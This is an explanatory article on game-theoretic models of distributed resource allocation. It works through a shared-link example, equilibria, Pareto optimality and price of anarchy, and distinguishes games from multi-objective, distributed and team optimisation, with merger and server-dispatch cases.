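# Modelling distributed resource allocation as a game, and how this differs from multi-objective and distributed optimisation

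## The parts of a game and a first example

Distributed resource allocation divides a shared resource, such as a radio channel, a network link or a set of servers, among several users when no single party sets every share. One way to model it is game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a game, each decision-maker sets only its own variable and ranks outcomes by its own measure. In multi-objective optimisation, by contrast, one controller sets all the variables while weighing several objectives. In distributed optimisation, many agents follow a prescribed procedure to solve one shared problem. These models can produce different allocations from the same resource and formulas, so it matters which one fits the situation.

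A small example introduces most of the ideas. Several users send data over one link of capacity 1, and user i picks a rate x_i between 0 and 1. The benefit to user i is x_i(1 - S), where S is the sum of all the rates. The factor 1 - S measures service quality, which falls steadily for everyone as the link fills and reaches zero when traffic equals capacity. The example comes from George Mason University's *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides that takes much of its material from the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*.

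### Players, strategies and utilities

A player is a decision-maker that sets at least one variable by its own criterion, and its choice affects others. On the link, the players are the n users. A player's strategy set contains all the choices open to it, here every rate from 0 to 1. A strategy profile consists of one choice for each player. For two users, (1/4, 1/2) is a profile.

A player's utility is the number it tries to maximise, and it depends on the whole profile. For the link, u_i = x_i(1 - S). If user 2 sends more, u_1 falls even if user 1 changes nothing. This is a cross effect, the change in one player's utility caused by a small change in another player's strategy. On the link, each extra unit of traffic from user 2 lowers u_1 by x_1, so the heaviest sender loses the most from other users' traffic.

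The players, their strategy sets and their utilities make up the strategic form of the game. In *Understanding Game Theory via Wireless Power Control*, Bacci, Sanguinetti and Luise (2015) treat reaching this description as the whole aim of the modelling step, with solving the game coming afterwards. They also stress that each player may have a different kind of utility. One user of the link might care about delay and another about battery life. The link in this example is symmetric only to keep the algebra short. The strategic form does not specify what would be good for the system as a whole, so anyone who wants to judge the outcome has to add that separately.

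### Best responses and the equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's utility when the others' strategies are held fixed. Write t for the total that everyone except user i sends. Then user i wants to maximise

x_i(1 - t - x_i).

The derivative with respect to x_i is 1 - t - 2x_i, which is zero at x_i = (1 - t)/2. The second derivative is -2, so this point is a maximum. If the others send more than 1 in total, the best choice is to send nothing. With two users, the best response to x_j is (1 - x_j)/2, so a user sends 1/2 if the other sends nothing and 1/4 if the other sends 1/2.

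A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. For two users both of these must hold at once:

x_1 = (1 - x_2)/2 and x_2 = (1 - x_1)/2.

Substituting the second into the first gives x_1 = (1 + x_1)/4, so x_1 = 1/3, and x_2 is the same. The users fill two thirds of the link, quality is 1/3, and each user gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 0.111. Neither can do better alone. For example, if user 2 stays at 1/3, user 1 gets about 0.104 by dropping to 1/4 and about 0.083 by rising to 1/2.

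For n users, the condition 1 - t - 2x_i = 0 rearranges to x_i = 1 - S. Since S is the same for everyone, all users who send anything send the same amount. Sending zero is a best response only when the others send at least 1 in total, but S is below 1 whenever anyone sends, because that user's x_i = 1 - S is positive. Every user therefore sends the same positive amount x, and x = 1 - nx. The only equilibrium is x = 1/(n+1), which gives each user a utility of 1/(n+1)^2.

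That last statement depends on how the model treats traffic at or beyond capacity. In the version that George Mason University teaches, the network fails once total traffic reaches 1 and everyone gets zero, whereas the formula x_i(1 - S) turns negative beyond capacity. The slides present 1/(n+1) as the unique solution, which is right for the formula but not quite right with the cut-off. Suppose two users both send at rate 1. With the cut-off, each gets zero and would still get zero if it alone changed its rate, so this useless outcome is also an equilibrium. Without the cut-off it is not an equilibrium, because either user would do better to stop sending. From here on, "the shared link" means the formula without the cut-off.

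Economists have known this algebra for much longer, from Cournot's model of firms that choose how much to produce. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Recitation 7 Notes* (2018) work through a version with two phone makers that produce q_1 and q_2, where each firm's profit is (1500 - q_1 - q_2) times its own output. Each firm's best response is half the difference between 1500 and the other's output. At equilibrium each produces 500, which is a third of 1500, the same fraction as on the link.

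### What the users lose

Suppose the two users each send 1/4 instead of 1/3. Quality rises to 1/2 and each user gets 1/8, or 0.125, which is more than the 0.111 each gets at the equilibrium. But 1/4 each is not an equilibrium, because either user can gain by switching to 3/8, the best response to 1/4. The user who switches gets about 0.141, while the other drops to about 0.094.

A profile is Pareto optimal when no other profile gives one player more without giving another less. The equilibrium at 1/3 each is not Pareto optimal, since both users do better at 1/4 each. On the link, the Pareto optimal profiles are exactly those where total traffic is 1/2. At any other nonzero total, the users could keep their shares of the traffic and scale the total to 1/2, and every user who sends anything would gain. If nobody sends, any user could start sending and gain without hurting the rest. The Pareto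 frontier is the set of utility combinations that the Pareto optimal profiles give. For two users it is the straight line from (1/4, 0) to (0, 1/4). At each end one user gets everything, so a Pareto optimal profile need not be fair.

Welfare measures how well the whole system does. It is the sum of the players' utilities unless a designer's own objective is stated. For the link, welfare is S(1 - S), which peaks at 1/4 when S = 1/2. At the two-user equilibrium it is 2/9. The price of anarchy is welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the best attainable welfare, so 1 means no loss. Here it is (2/9)/(1/4) = 8/9.

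Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed the comparison in *Worst-case Equilibria* and called it the coordination ratio. They were considering Internet users who act selfishly on a network that no authority regulates. They measured costs, so the ratio is at least 1, and a higher value is worse. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) explain in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* that, because the ratio uses the worst equilibrium, a value near 1 guarantees that all equilibria are close to optimal, and central control over the players would then add little.

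No such guarantee holds for the link as the number of users n grows. Welfare at the equilibrium is n/(n+1)^2, which falls toward zero, while the best attainable welfare is 1/4 for any n.

| Users | Each sends | Total sent | Each gets | Welfare | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.139 | 0.56 |
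| 10 | 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.0083 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.04 |

Ten users at the equilibrium produce a welfare of about 0.083, against a maximum of 0.25. If each had sent 1/20, each would have earned 0.025, about three times as much. The derivative of user i's own utility with respect to x_i is 1 - S - x_i, while the derivative of welfare is 1 - 2S. The gap between them is the sum of the other users' sending rates, which measures the harm that user i does to them and ignores. With only one user, the gap is zero. With many, each user bears only a tiny share of the harm they cause, so each keeps sending more until the link is nearly full.

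### What the solution assumes

To solve their first game, Bacci and colleagues assume that the players are rational, that each controls only its own strategy, and that each knows the others' payoffs. They also assume that the players choose simultaneously and only once, which makes the game static. Each assumption has a different role in the calculation above.

Rationality here means only that a player maximises its utility. This assumption lets us model a user's behaviour as (1 - t)/2. If user 2's software always sent 1/4, user 2 would be part of the surroundings and user 1 would send 3/8.

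We hold t constant when differentiating because each user controls only their own choice. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) explicitly assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. If two users could sign a binding agreement, they would have no reason to settle for 1/3 each.

Simultaneous choice keeps t constant in a second sense, because nobody can react to a rate they have not seen. If the utility functions stay the same but user 1 commits first and user 2 observes x_1, user 1 knows that user 2 will answer with (1 - x_1)/2. User 1 then does best by sending 1/2, and user 2 responds with 1/4. This gives user 1 a utility of 1/8 and user 2 only 1/16.

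To argue that players who choose only once will reach the equilibrium of 1/3 each, we must assume that they know the utilities. Checking that it is an equilibrium does not require this assumption. *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (Lasaulce, Debbah and Altman, 2009) gives the usual requirement, which is that every player knows the full strategic form and that the players' rationality is common knowledge, so each knows the others are rational, knows that they know it, and so on. For two users this suffices. Sending more than 1/2 is never worthwhile, whatever the other user does. A user who knows this will never send less than 1/4. Given that, the other will never send more than 3/8, and repeating the argument narrows the range towards 1/3.

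With three or more users, the same reasoning rules out no more rates after its first step. Two others sending up to 1/2 each might fill the link, so even a rate of zero remains defensible. Each user then needs to predict correctly what the rest will send, and rationality alone is not enough for that. Users might learn what to expect by adjusting their rates repeatedly, though repeated best responses may not converge.

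### Mixed strategies and Nash's theorem

Some games have no equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice. For example, if a transmitter picks one of two channels and a jammer picks one to block, one of them would always have done better by switching. A mixed strategy gives each available choice a probability, and the player then maximises its expected utility. If both players choose a channel by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by changing its probabilities, so this is an equilibrium. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) proved that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and finitely many choices for each, has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. His 1951 paper gave a more direct proof, using a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards any choice that would do better than the player's current mix. The rule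 is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile of mixed strategies unchanged. In that profile no choice can do better than the player's current mix, because otherwise the rule would reduce the probability of the least profitable choice in use and so change the profile. Nash's theorem establishes only that an equilibrium exists, and a game may have several. The theorem also does not cover the shared link, where each user has infinitely many rates to choose from. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (Bacci, Lasaulce and colleagues, 2015) gives the companion result for that case, which requires continuous utilities and compact strategy sets (for rates, closed and bounded ones). The link meets both conditions, and its equilibrium needs no randomising.

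### How network engineers came to use games

Communications research was slow to adopt these tools. Lasaulce and colleagues count few game-theoretic papers on communication problems in the fifty years after Claude Shannon founded information theory in the late 1940s, but a great many in the fifteen years before 2009. They attribute part of the change to regulators, who opened unlicensed radio bands to anyone and so created a game among the devices using them. Cognitive radios, which sense the spectrum and adapt to it, raised similar problems. Better signal processing made it realistic to model a terminal as observing and reacting quickly. Researchers had also moved from the single-user channel to networks in which terminals share power, spectrum and routes.

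Nagle (1985) saw the connection well before the surge. *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* considers computers sending packets through a switch that serves them in order of arrival. The computer that sends the most packets gets the most capacity, so each gains by sending more, but total throughput then drops and may fall to zero. Nagle likened this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a free resource because each gains from using more of it. He proposed giving each source its own queue and serving the queues in turn, so that a computer no longer gains by flooding the switch. He also noted that, unusually, the players in a network are computers running preprogrammed strategies. He did not find this reassuring, because a programmer can tune the strategy to benefit one machine at the network's expense, and he already saw signs of that in the software of a popular workstation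 manufacturer.

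## How to tell a game from a multi-objective or distributed optimisation problem

Whether to treat Nagle's computers as players on the shared link depends on who chose the programs they ran and for whose benefit. The utility functions alone do not determine what kind of problem it is. Most cases can be classified by asking, in order, who sets each variable, whose objective that party serves, and whether it follows a prescribed decision rule or chooses its own.

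### The three questions

Whether a problem is a game depends on who sets each variable. If one party sets them all, the problem is optimisation, even if many devices carry out the decisions. It is ordinary optimisation if there is one measure to maximise and multi-objective optimisation if there are several, so having several objectives does not show that a problem is a game. Basar and Cruz (1981), in *Concepts and Methods in Multi-Person Coordination and Control*, observe that control theory usually attaches multiple objectives to a single decision-maker.

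When several parties set variables, whether the problem is a game depends on whose measure each party serves. Different cost functions are not enough to make it a game, because agents in distributed optimisation often have them too. Li, Xie and Hong (2020), in *Distributed Aggregative Optimization over Multi-Agent Networks*, describe a network in which each agent knows only its own cost function but works to minimise the sum of them all, which makes the problem distributed optimisation and not a game.

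One way to tell these problems apart is by whether the agents' way of choosing is prescribed. Agents in distributed optimisation share an objective and follow a common rule. Members of a team also share an objective, but each has to decide for itself, often without knowing what the others know. Players in a game decide for themselves, each according to its own utility. Basar and Cruz regard a problem with several decision-makers as incompletely formulated until the modeller has stated how they choose, because a decision-maker whose cost depends on the others' decisions cannot minimise it independently of those decisions.

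| Model | Who sets the variables | Measure served | Way of choosing | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimisation | One controller | One objective | Its own | The best profile |
| Multi-objective optimisation | One controller | Several objectives | Its own, after weighing them | A Pareto optimal profile |
| Distributed optimisation | Many agents | One shared problem | A common rule | The best profile for the shared problem |
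| Team problem | Several members | One shared utility | Each member's own, on its own information | The best set of decision rules |
| Game | Several players | Each player's own utility | Each player's own | An equilibrium |

The table assumes that the parties affect one another. If every cross effect is zero, each party has its own ordinary optimisation problem.

Two problems with the same agents and costs can belong in different rows. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on large populations of agents, defines such a pair. If the agents compete, the usual aim is to find a Nash equilibrium. If they cooperate to reduce their average cost, the monograph suggests imagining a single entity that works out the best profile and sends each agent its part. The modeller therefore has to find out who controls the devices and on whose behalf, because the cost functions do not include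 this.

### Crusoe and the exchange economy

The questions about control and measure are as old as game theory. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, compared Robinson Crusoe with a participant in an exchange economy. Crusoe controls every variable on which his satisfaction depends, so he faces an ordinary maximum problem, which may be hard to calculate but is not hard to understand. The participant also wants the best result, but it depends on other people's actions as well as his own. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called his situation "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They added that each participant follows a different principle and that none determines all the variables affecting his interest.

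Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that Crusoe cannot control everything either, such as the weather. But weather follows statistical laws, so he can assign probabilities to it and maximise his expected satisfaction. They argued that a participant cannot treat other participants this way, because they are also reasoning about what everyone will do. A user of the shared link therefore has an ordinary optimisation problem if the background traffic is random with a known distribution, but is in a game if the traffic comes from someone who is also choosing a rate by reasoning about what others will do.

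They also distinguished giving one participant more variables, which only makes a problem technically harder, from adding a participant, which changes the nature of the problem. A controller with a thousand devices is still in Crusoe's position, unlike two independent users with one variable each.

They wrote that no principle can consist in maximising two functions at once, because in general one function will not peak where the other does. In their view, anyone who has an order of importance or a weighted average in mind should state it. Multi-objective optimisation does this in two stages, first identifying the Pareto optimal profiles and then using a stated preference to pick one.

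### The shared link solved three ways

Suppose two users start at (0.1, 0.3). The total is 0.4, so quality is 0.6, and the users get 0.06 and 0.18.

Under multi-objective optimisation, the controller can reach any Pareto optimal profile, which on the link means any split with a total of 1/2, including (1/4, 1/4), (0.15, 0.35) and (1/2, 0). The starting point does not matter because the controller can impose new rates. The two utilities add up to 1/4 for every such split, so choosing between them requires another criterion for how much each user should get.

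Under distributed optimisation, each user's device sets its own rate but follows a common rule. Let the rule be to climb the gradient of the sum, so that each device changes its rate in proportion to the derivative of S(1 - S) with respect to that rate. This derivative is

1 - 2S = 1 - 2x_1 - 2x_2,

which is the same for both devices. At (0.1, 0.3) it equals 0.2. If each device moves by a tenth of the derivative at every step, the rates go to (0.12, 0.32), then (0.132, 0.332), and approach (0.15, 0.35). The gap of 0.2 between the users never changes, because both devices always move by the same amount. The rule therefore finds one of the controller's options, but the starting point decides which. The utilities at the end are 0.075 and 0.175. User 2 finishes slightly below its starting utility of 0.18, even though the sum has risen from 0.24 to 0.25.

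In the game, each user climbs the gradient of its own utility, which is

1 - 2x_i - x_j,

where j is the other user. At (0.1, 0.3) this equals 0.5 for user 1 and 0.3 for user 2. With the same step size the rates go to (0.15, 0.33) and then (0.187, 0.349). User 2 rises above 1/3 for a while and falls back as user 1 catches up, and both approach the equilibrium at (1/3, 1/3). The sum is lower there than under the common rule, but user 1 gets about 0.111 instead of the 0.075 it gets at (0.15, 0.35). An allocation with the highest possible welfare can still be one that a particular user would rather avoid.

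The two climbing procedures differ by a single term:

(1 - 2x_i - x_j) + (-x_j) = 1 - 2x_i - 2x_j.

The bracket on the left is the derivative of user i's own utility, and the term -x_j is user i's effect on user j's utility. At the starting point, adding this term lowers the derivative from 0.5 to 0.2 for user 1 and from 0.3 to 0.2 for user 2. At (0.15, 0.35), the users' own derivatives are still 0.35 and 0.15, so each would gain by sending more. The devices stop there only because the common rule makes them take into account the harm to the other user.

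This holds well beyond the link. Carnevale, Mimmo and Notarstefano (2024), in *A Unifying System Theory Framework for Distributed Optimization and Games*, write both kinds of problem as a variational inequality. For costs that the agents want to minimise, this means finding an allowed profile x* such that

(x - x*)ᵀF(x*) ≥ 0 for every allowed profile x,

where F is a list with one entry for each agent. The inequality states that no small allowed move away from x* gives a first-order improvement according to the derivatives in F. When the agents cooperate, entry i is the derivative of the total cost with respect to x_i. When they compete, it is the derivative of agent i's own cost.

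Li and colleagues give a two-agent example with different numbers. Agent 1 wants x_1 to be near 1, agent 2 wants x_2 to be near 2, and both want the average of the two variables to be near zero. Their costs are

f_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 + (x_1 + x_2)^2/4 and f_2 = (x_2 - 2)^2 + (x_1 + x_2)^2/4.

Minimising the sum of the agents' costs gives (1/4, 5/4), with a total cost of 2.25. If each agent minimises only its own cost, the equilibrium is (1/2, 3/2), with a total cost of 2.5. Each agent stays closer to its own target at the equilibrium because it ignores how the average affects the other agent's cost.

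### Where two tutorials draw the line

Giacomo Bacci co-wrote two tutorials in 2015 that distinguish games from related problems in slightly different ways. According to both, someone has full control over the variables in multi-objective optimisation, whereas each player in a game has only partial control.

Two papers by Bacci and colleagues differ on how to tell a game from distributed optimisation. In the short lecture note on power control, they write that one of the most important differences is that agents in distributed optimisation follow "some common given rules", while players decide independently. This criterion concerns only how agents choose. In the longer tutorial on signal processing, they write that distributed optimisation usually has one objective function common to all agents. They consider it more important that distributed optimisation conventionally has a single designer,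 who supplies strategies that the agents "strictly follow", whereas players in a game can be free to choose their own.

The criteria give the same answer for many systems, but they conflict in two simple cases. First, suppose a manufacturer installs identical software in both devices on the link, and the software makes each device climb the gradient of its own utility. The devices follow a common rule from a single designer, which suggests distributed optimisation, but they have no common objective, which suggests a game. The rule takes them to (1/3, 1/3), so it is a prescribed, distributed method for calculating the equilibrium of a game.

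Now suppose that two independent operators both want to maximise total welfare, and nobody tells them how. Their common objective suggests distributed optimisation, but the absence of a rule or a designer suggests a game. The signal-processing tutorial lists games with a common utility as simple examples of potential games, in which a single function tracks the change in any player's utility when only that player changes strategy.

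The conflict disappears if the modeller answers the questions about the measure and the rule separately. The independent operators share a measure and make their own choices, so they have a team problem. The identical devices have separate utilities and a prescribed rule, a combination the table does not include, and the right model depends on why the manufacturer chose that rule. If the software does what each owner would want anyway, a game is the right model and the software is just a way of playing it. If the manufacturer wanted the highest total welfare, it faced a distributed optimisation problem and picked a rule that does not solve it. Sometimes a designer assigns separate utilities on purpose. Marden and Shamma (2018), in *Game Theory and Control*, include in distributed control the design of both a game and the rules for playing it, so that the parts of a system together achieve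 a collective objective.

### Team problems

A shared objective removes the conflict between decision-makers, but they may still fail to coordinate. If two users of the link both want to maximise total welfare, any split that adds up to 1/2 is optimal. But if each expects the other to send nothing and so sends 1/2, the link fills up and both get nothing.

Economists began to study this situation in the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation, and studying it as a first step towards analysing more complicated ones. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different variables and may act on different information. He places the theory between individual decision-making under uncertainty and game theory.

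A variation on the link shows how separate information matters. Suppose each of two users has data to send only half the time, independently of the other, and neither can see whether the other is active. If each sends a when active, then both are sending a quarter of the time and exactly one is sending half the time. Average welfare is

(1/4) × 2a(1 - 2a) + (1/2) × a(1 - a) = a - (3/2)a^2.

This is highest at a = 1/3, where it equals 1/6, or about 0.167, and giving the two users different rates does not raise it. A controller who could see both users would send a total of 1/2 whenever anyone had data, which is three quarters of the time, and would average 3/16, or about 0.188. If each active user instead maximised its own expected utility, both would send 0.4 and average welfare would be 0.16. In this example, the lack of information lowers average welfare by about 0.021 and the conflict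 of interest lowers it by a further 0.007, so selfishness accounts for only part of the loss.

Basar and Cruz distinguish a team's best solution from person-by-person optimality, a weaker condition in which no member can improve the result alone. Every best solution meets this condition, but some solutions that meet it are not the best. For example, two radios might share a utility of 1 if both use channel A, 2 if both use channel B and 0 if they use different channels. Both using A is person-by-person optimal, since a radio that switched alone would lose contact, but both using B is better. When all members have the same utility function, person-by-person optimality is the same as a Nash equilibrium, so a team can reach an equilibrium that is worse for every member than another outcome.

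The same thing can happen with continuous variables. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) attributes the difference between coordinated and uncoordinated solutions to second-order properties of the agents' cost functions. For example, two agents might share the utility 4xy - x^2 - y^2, where one sets x and the other sets y. At (0, 0), both first derivatives are zero, and utility falls if either agent moves alone. But if both move by the same amount d, utility rises by 2d^2, an improvement that checking each agent's variable separately would miss.

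In some teams, the person-by-person optimal solution is unique and is also the best one for the team. Radner proved this in a 1962 journal paper for a class of teams with smooth, strictly convex costs. Radner and Marschak had circulated an early version of the work in *Team Decision Problems* (1955). The result applies to static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes.

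The boundary between a team problem and distributed optimisation is not sharp. The economists Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a team whose members follow strategies set by a central authority. The authority considers what each member might observe, then specifies which messages to send and what to do in each case. In a team problem, the modeller usually still has to find the best rule for each member given limited information, while in distributed optimisation the modeller usually has to find a procedure that lets the agents exchange enough information to solve the shared problem.

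### Borderline cases

If one firm owns every device on a link and wants the highest total rate, it faces an optimisation problem rather than a game, however many devices there are and wherever they are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Crusoe model covers this case because it applies to any economy organised under a single will. If the firm lets each device calculate its own rate by a common rule, the problem is distributed optimisation.

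The answer can change if the firm puts a manager in charge of each device. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) analyses an organisation whose employees may want something different from its head. If the employees share the head's preferences, or act as though they do, the organisation is a team. If they try to maximise their own pay, it becomes an n-person game. Which model applies therefore depends partly on the pay scheme. On the link, managers whose pay rises with x_i(1 - S) would end up at the equilibrium of 1/3 each. If each manager instead received a fixed salary and a positive share of the total, they would maximise their pay by maximising the total, so their interests would no longer conflict.

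Groves also considers the information managers send to headquarters. Headquarters uses it to make decisions that affect each manager's unit, so a manager paid only on that unit's profit may gain by sending false information. A firm in which headquarters formally sets every rate can therefore still contain a game, because managers choose what to report.

If several firms each own many devices, the model can combine distributed optimisation within each firm with a game between firms. Researchers call this an N-cluster game. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in N-Cluster Games with Fully Uncoordinated Constant Step-Sizes* (2020) defines it as a game in which the agents within a cluster cooperate to minimise their cluster's cost and act together as a "virtual player" against the other clusters. *On the linear convergence of distributed Nash equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2020)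 notes that the model reduces to distributed optimisation when there is only one cluster, and to an ordinary noncooperative game when each cluster has only one agent.

Suppose four devices share the link. Welfare depends on who owns them, even though the devices and the formula for each device's utility stay the same. With one owner, the best total is 1/2 and welfare is 0.25. If two firms own two devices each, a firm's utility is its combined traffic times 1 - S, as for the two users above, so each firm sends 1/3 in total and welfare is about 0.222. With four separate owners, each device sends 1/5 and welfare drops to 0.16. *Gradient Play in n-Cluster Games with Zero-Order Information* (2021) describes the member agents as the actual decision-makers because they control the variables. The agents do the calculating, but they serve their cluster's cost, so the criterion belongs to the cluster,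 which in this example is the firm.

Factory-set rules that owners can change are the hardest case to classify. While everyone leaves the settings alone, the devices carry out distributed optimisation. But at (0.15, 0.35), the owner of device 1 could raise its utility from 0.075 to about 0.106 by switching to a rate of 0.325. If owners can find such a change and are willing to make it, they are players, and keeping the factory setting is one of their strategies. The right model depends on practical facts, such as whether the settings are locked and whether an owner would notice the gain. A device's row in the table can therefore change when somebody publishes instructions for changing its settings.

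## Choosing the players and what each one controls

Once the modeller has established that a situation is a game, they list the players and what each can choose. Mistakes at this step are hard to spot later because the algebra still works and gives an equilibrium of a different game.

### The test for a player

Anything counts as a player if it sets at least one variable, does so by its own criterion, and changes what somebody else gets. In their signal-processing tutorial, Bacci and colleagues allow a player to be a machine, a program, a person, an animal, a living cell or even a molecule, because a game is primarily a mathematical tool.

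Devices usually set variables to serve someone else's goals. For example, a phone that sets its own transmission rate does so to serve its owner. The modeller can treat either the phone or the owner as the player, because the utility is the same, but not both. An owner with two phones is one player who controls two variables.

| Party | A player if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Device | It alone stands for its owner in the model | One of the variables its owner sets |
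| Owner | It can change the settings, and others feel the effect | Part of the surroundings, with a fixed amount of traffic |
| Network operator | It sets a price or a priority for its own benefit | A fixed rule for dividing the resource |
| Regulator | It picks limits or charges according to how it expects users to react | A limit on the strategy sets or a number in the utilities |
| Chance event | Never | A random variable with known probabilities |

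Chance events affect everyone, but nobody chooses them for gain. Rasmusen (1999), in *The Rules of the Game*, calls chance "Nature" and treats it as a pseudo-player that acts at set points with set probabilities. In his example, two dry-cleaning firms face a recession with probability 0.3. A practical test of whether something is a player or a chance event is whether it would behave differently if the others' utilities changed. A jammer would change how it disturbs a radio channel, but a thunderstorm would not.

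### Price-setters and designers

Someone who sets a price for everyone else can be modelled as a player who moves first if the model has to explain the price, or left outside the game if it doesn't. Suppose the operator of the shared link charges p for each unit of traffic, so that user i's utility is x_i(1 - S - p). With two users, each sends (1 - p)/3 at equilibrium. If a regulator has fixed p at 0.2 and will not revise it, p is a constant in the utilities. Each user sends about 0.267, and the model doesn't have to explain why the regulator chose that price.

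If the operator sets the price p to maximise its revenue, it is a player with revenue as its utility. It moves first, because the users see the price before they choose their rates. Its revenue is 2p(1 - p)/3, which is highest at p = 1/2. Each user then sends 1/6 and the operator earns 1/6.

The order of moves matters. Suppose the price is capped at 1 and users must choose how much to send without seeing it. The operator would earn more by raising the price whatever they sent, so the only equilibrium has a price of 1 and an empty link. A price-setter can therefore act as first mover only if it can commit, which means users must believe that it will not raise the price once they have started sending.

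A designer who cares about welfare can be a first mover too, with welfare as its utility. If the question is only how users behave under a given design, the modeller can leave the designer out.

Sometimes a whole group of players moves first. In *Horizontal mergers and successive oligopoly* (Ziss, 2004), manufacturers choose their output knowing how it will affect the wholesale price. Retailers then take that price as given and compete by choosing how much to sell. They are still players, because each one's sales lower the retail price for the rest. For a broad class of demand curves, Ziss finds that a merger of retailers raises the retail price but leaves the wholesale price unchanged. The result might be different if retailers could bargain over the wholesale price.

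### When two players merge

Three users of the shared link each send 1/4 at equilibrium and get a payoff of 1/16. If users 2 and 3 come under one owner, the devices and formulas stay the same, but the game has only two players. The merged pair then sends 1/3 in total and gets 1/9, or 1/18 for each member. User 1 also sends 1/3 and gets 1/9. Merging therefore lowers the payoff of each member of the pair by about 11 per cent and raises user 1's by 78 per cent.

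*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) pointed out this effect in Cournot's model. Economists usually treated a merged firm as one player with several plants, but they had not noticed that, under this assumption, some mergers lower the merging firms' joint profit. *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (Dunaway, 2017) works through the three-firm case, which has the same algebra as the link.

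The loss comes from user 1's reaction to the merger. Before the merger, users 2 and 3 send 1/2 between them, and each ignores the harm it does to the other. A single owner takes that harm into account, so if user 1 stayed at 1/4, the owner would cut the pair's traffic to 3/8 and get about 0.141, more than the 0.125 that the two used to get together. But user 1 sends more when the pair sends less, and ends up taking half of the capacity that the pair gave up.

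The pair could still send 1/2, but that is not its best response to 1/4, so user 1 has no reason to expect it. If merging also lets the pair commit to a rate first, as Dunaway goes on to assume, it sends 1/2, user 1 responds with 1/4, and everyone gets what they had before. With four users, a pair that merges and moves first gains a little, from 0.080 to 0.083 in total, while each outsider falls from 0.040 to 0.028.

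If m of n users merge and nobody moves first, n - m + 1 players remain and the merged group gets 1/(n - m + 2)^2. Its members used to get m/(n + 1)^2 between them, so merging pays only if

(n + 1)^2 > m(n - m + 2)^2.

With ten users, at least nine have to merge for the merger to be profitable. The required share is lowest with five users, where a merger of four just breaks even, so economists speak of an 80 per cent rule. Ziss notes that this figure is specific to straight-line demand. For more general demand curves, a merger that reduces output and saves no costs is profitable only if it includes more than half of the firms.

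On the link, the merger raises total welfare from 3/16 to 2/9 because the users send less. In a product market, the same cut in output raises the price buyers pay. Cournot's model represents buyers only by a demand curve, not as players, so a modeller who wants to count their losses has to calculate them separately.

The list of players may also need to include parties that have not joined yet. *Horizontal Mergers with Free Entry* (Davidson and Mukherjee, 2004) lets firms decide whether to enter a market in which some of them will later merge. Suppose joining the link costs 0.05. Three users join, since each gets 0.0625, but a fourth would bring everyone down to 0.04. If two of the three merge, a newcomer can join, because three players would again get 0.0625 each. The outsider then gains nothing from the merger, and the merged pair's total falls from 0.125 to 0.0625. Davidson and Mukherjee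 find that with free entry, outsiders never profit from a merger, and the merging firms profit only if it lowers their costs enough.

### A few dispatchers or very many

The number of players matters in a similar way when users share servers. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) models users who each produce a stream of computing jobs and spread it over servers of different speeds. Each user has a dispatcher that routes the jobs. Kishor and Niyogi treat the dispatcher as a proxy with no choices of its own, so a user and its dispatcher count as one player.

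Player i's strategy is a list of fractions, where x_ij is the share of its jobs that goes to server j. The fractions add up to 1. Jobs arrive at random, and a server with speed μ_j and total load λ_j takes 1/(μ_j - λ_j) on average to finish one, including the time in the queue. The player's cost is the average over its own jobs,

x_i1/(μ_1 - λ_1) + x_i2/(μ_2 - λ_2) + ...,

and its utility is minus this cost. Each server's load must stay below its speed, so the fractions open to one player depend on what the others send.

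Suppose two servers with speeds 4 and 1 share a total load of 3. With one dispatcher, dividing the load is an ordinary optimisation problem, and the solution gives each server spare capacity in proportion to the square root of its speed. The total spare capacity is 5 - 3 = 2, and the square roots are 2 and 1, so the fast server keeps 4/3 free and the slow one 2/3. Their loads are therefore 8/3 and 1/3. Jobs take 3/4 of a time unit on the fast server and 3/2 on the slow one, for a mean of 5/6, or about 0.833.

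With n equal dispatchers, write d_j for the spare capacity of server j. At the symmetric equilibrium,

1/d_j + λ_j/(n d_j^2)

is the same for every server in use. The term 1/d_j is the time an extra job takes, and the other term is the delay it causes to the same player's other jobs. With one dispatcher, that delay covers all the jobs in the system. As n grows it shrinks towards zero, because the delay falls almost entirely on other players. Solving this condition for different numbers of dispatchers gives the following results.

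| Equal dispatchers | Load on fast server | Load on slow server | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.667 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 2.728 | 0.272 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 2.891 | 0.109 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 2.986 | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| Very many | 3.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Adding a second dispatcher increases the average job time by less than 1 per cent, while having very many increases it by 20 per cent. With very many dispatchers, every job goes to the fast server and takes 1 time unit. The slow server stays idle because a job moved there would also take 1 time unit, and so would finish no sooner.

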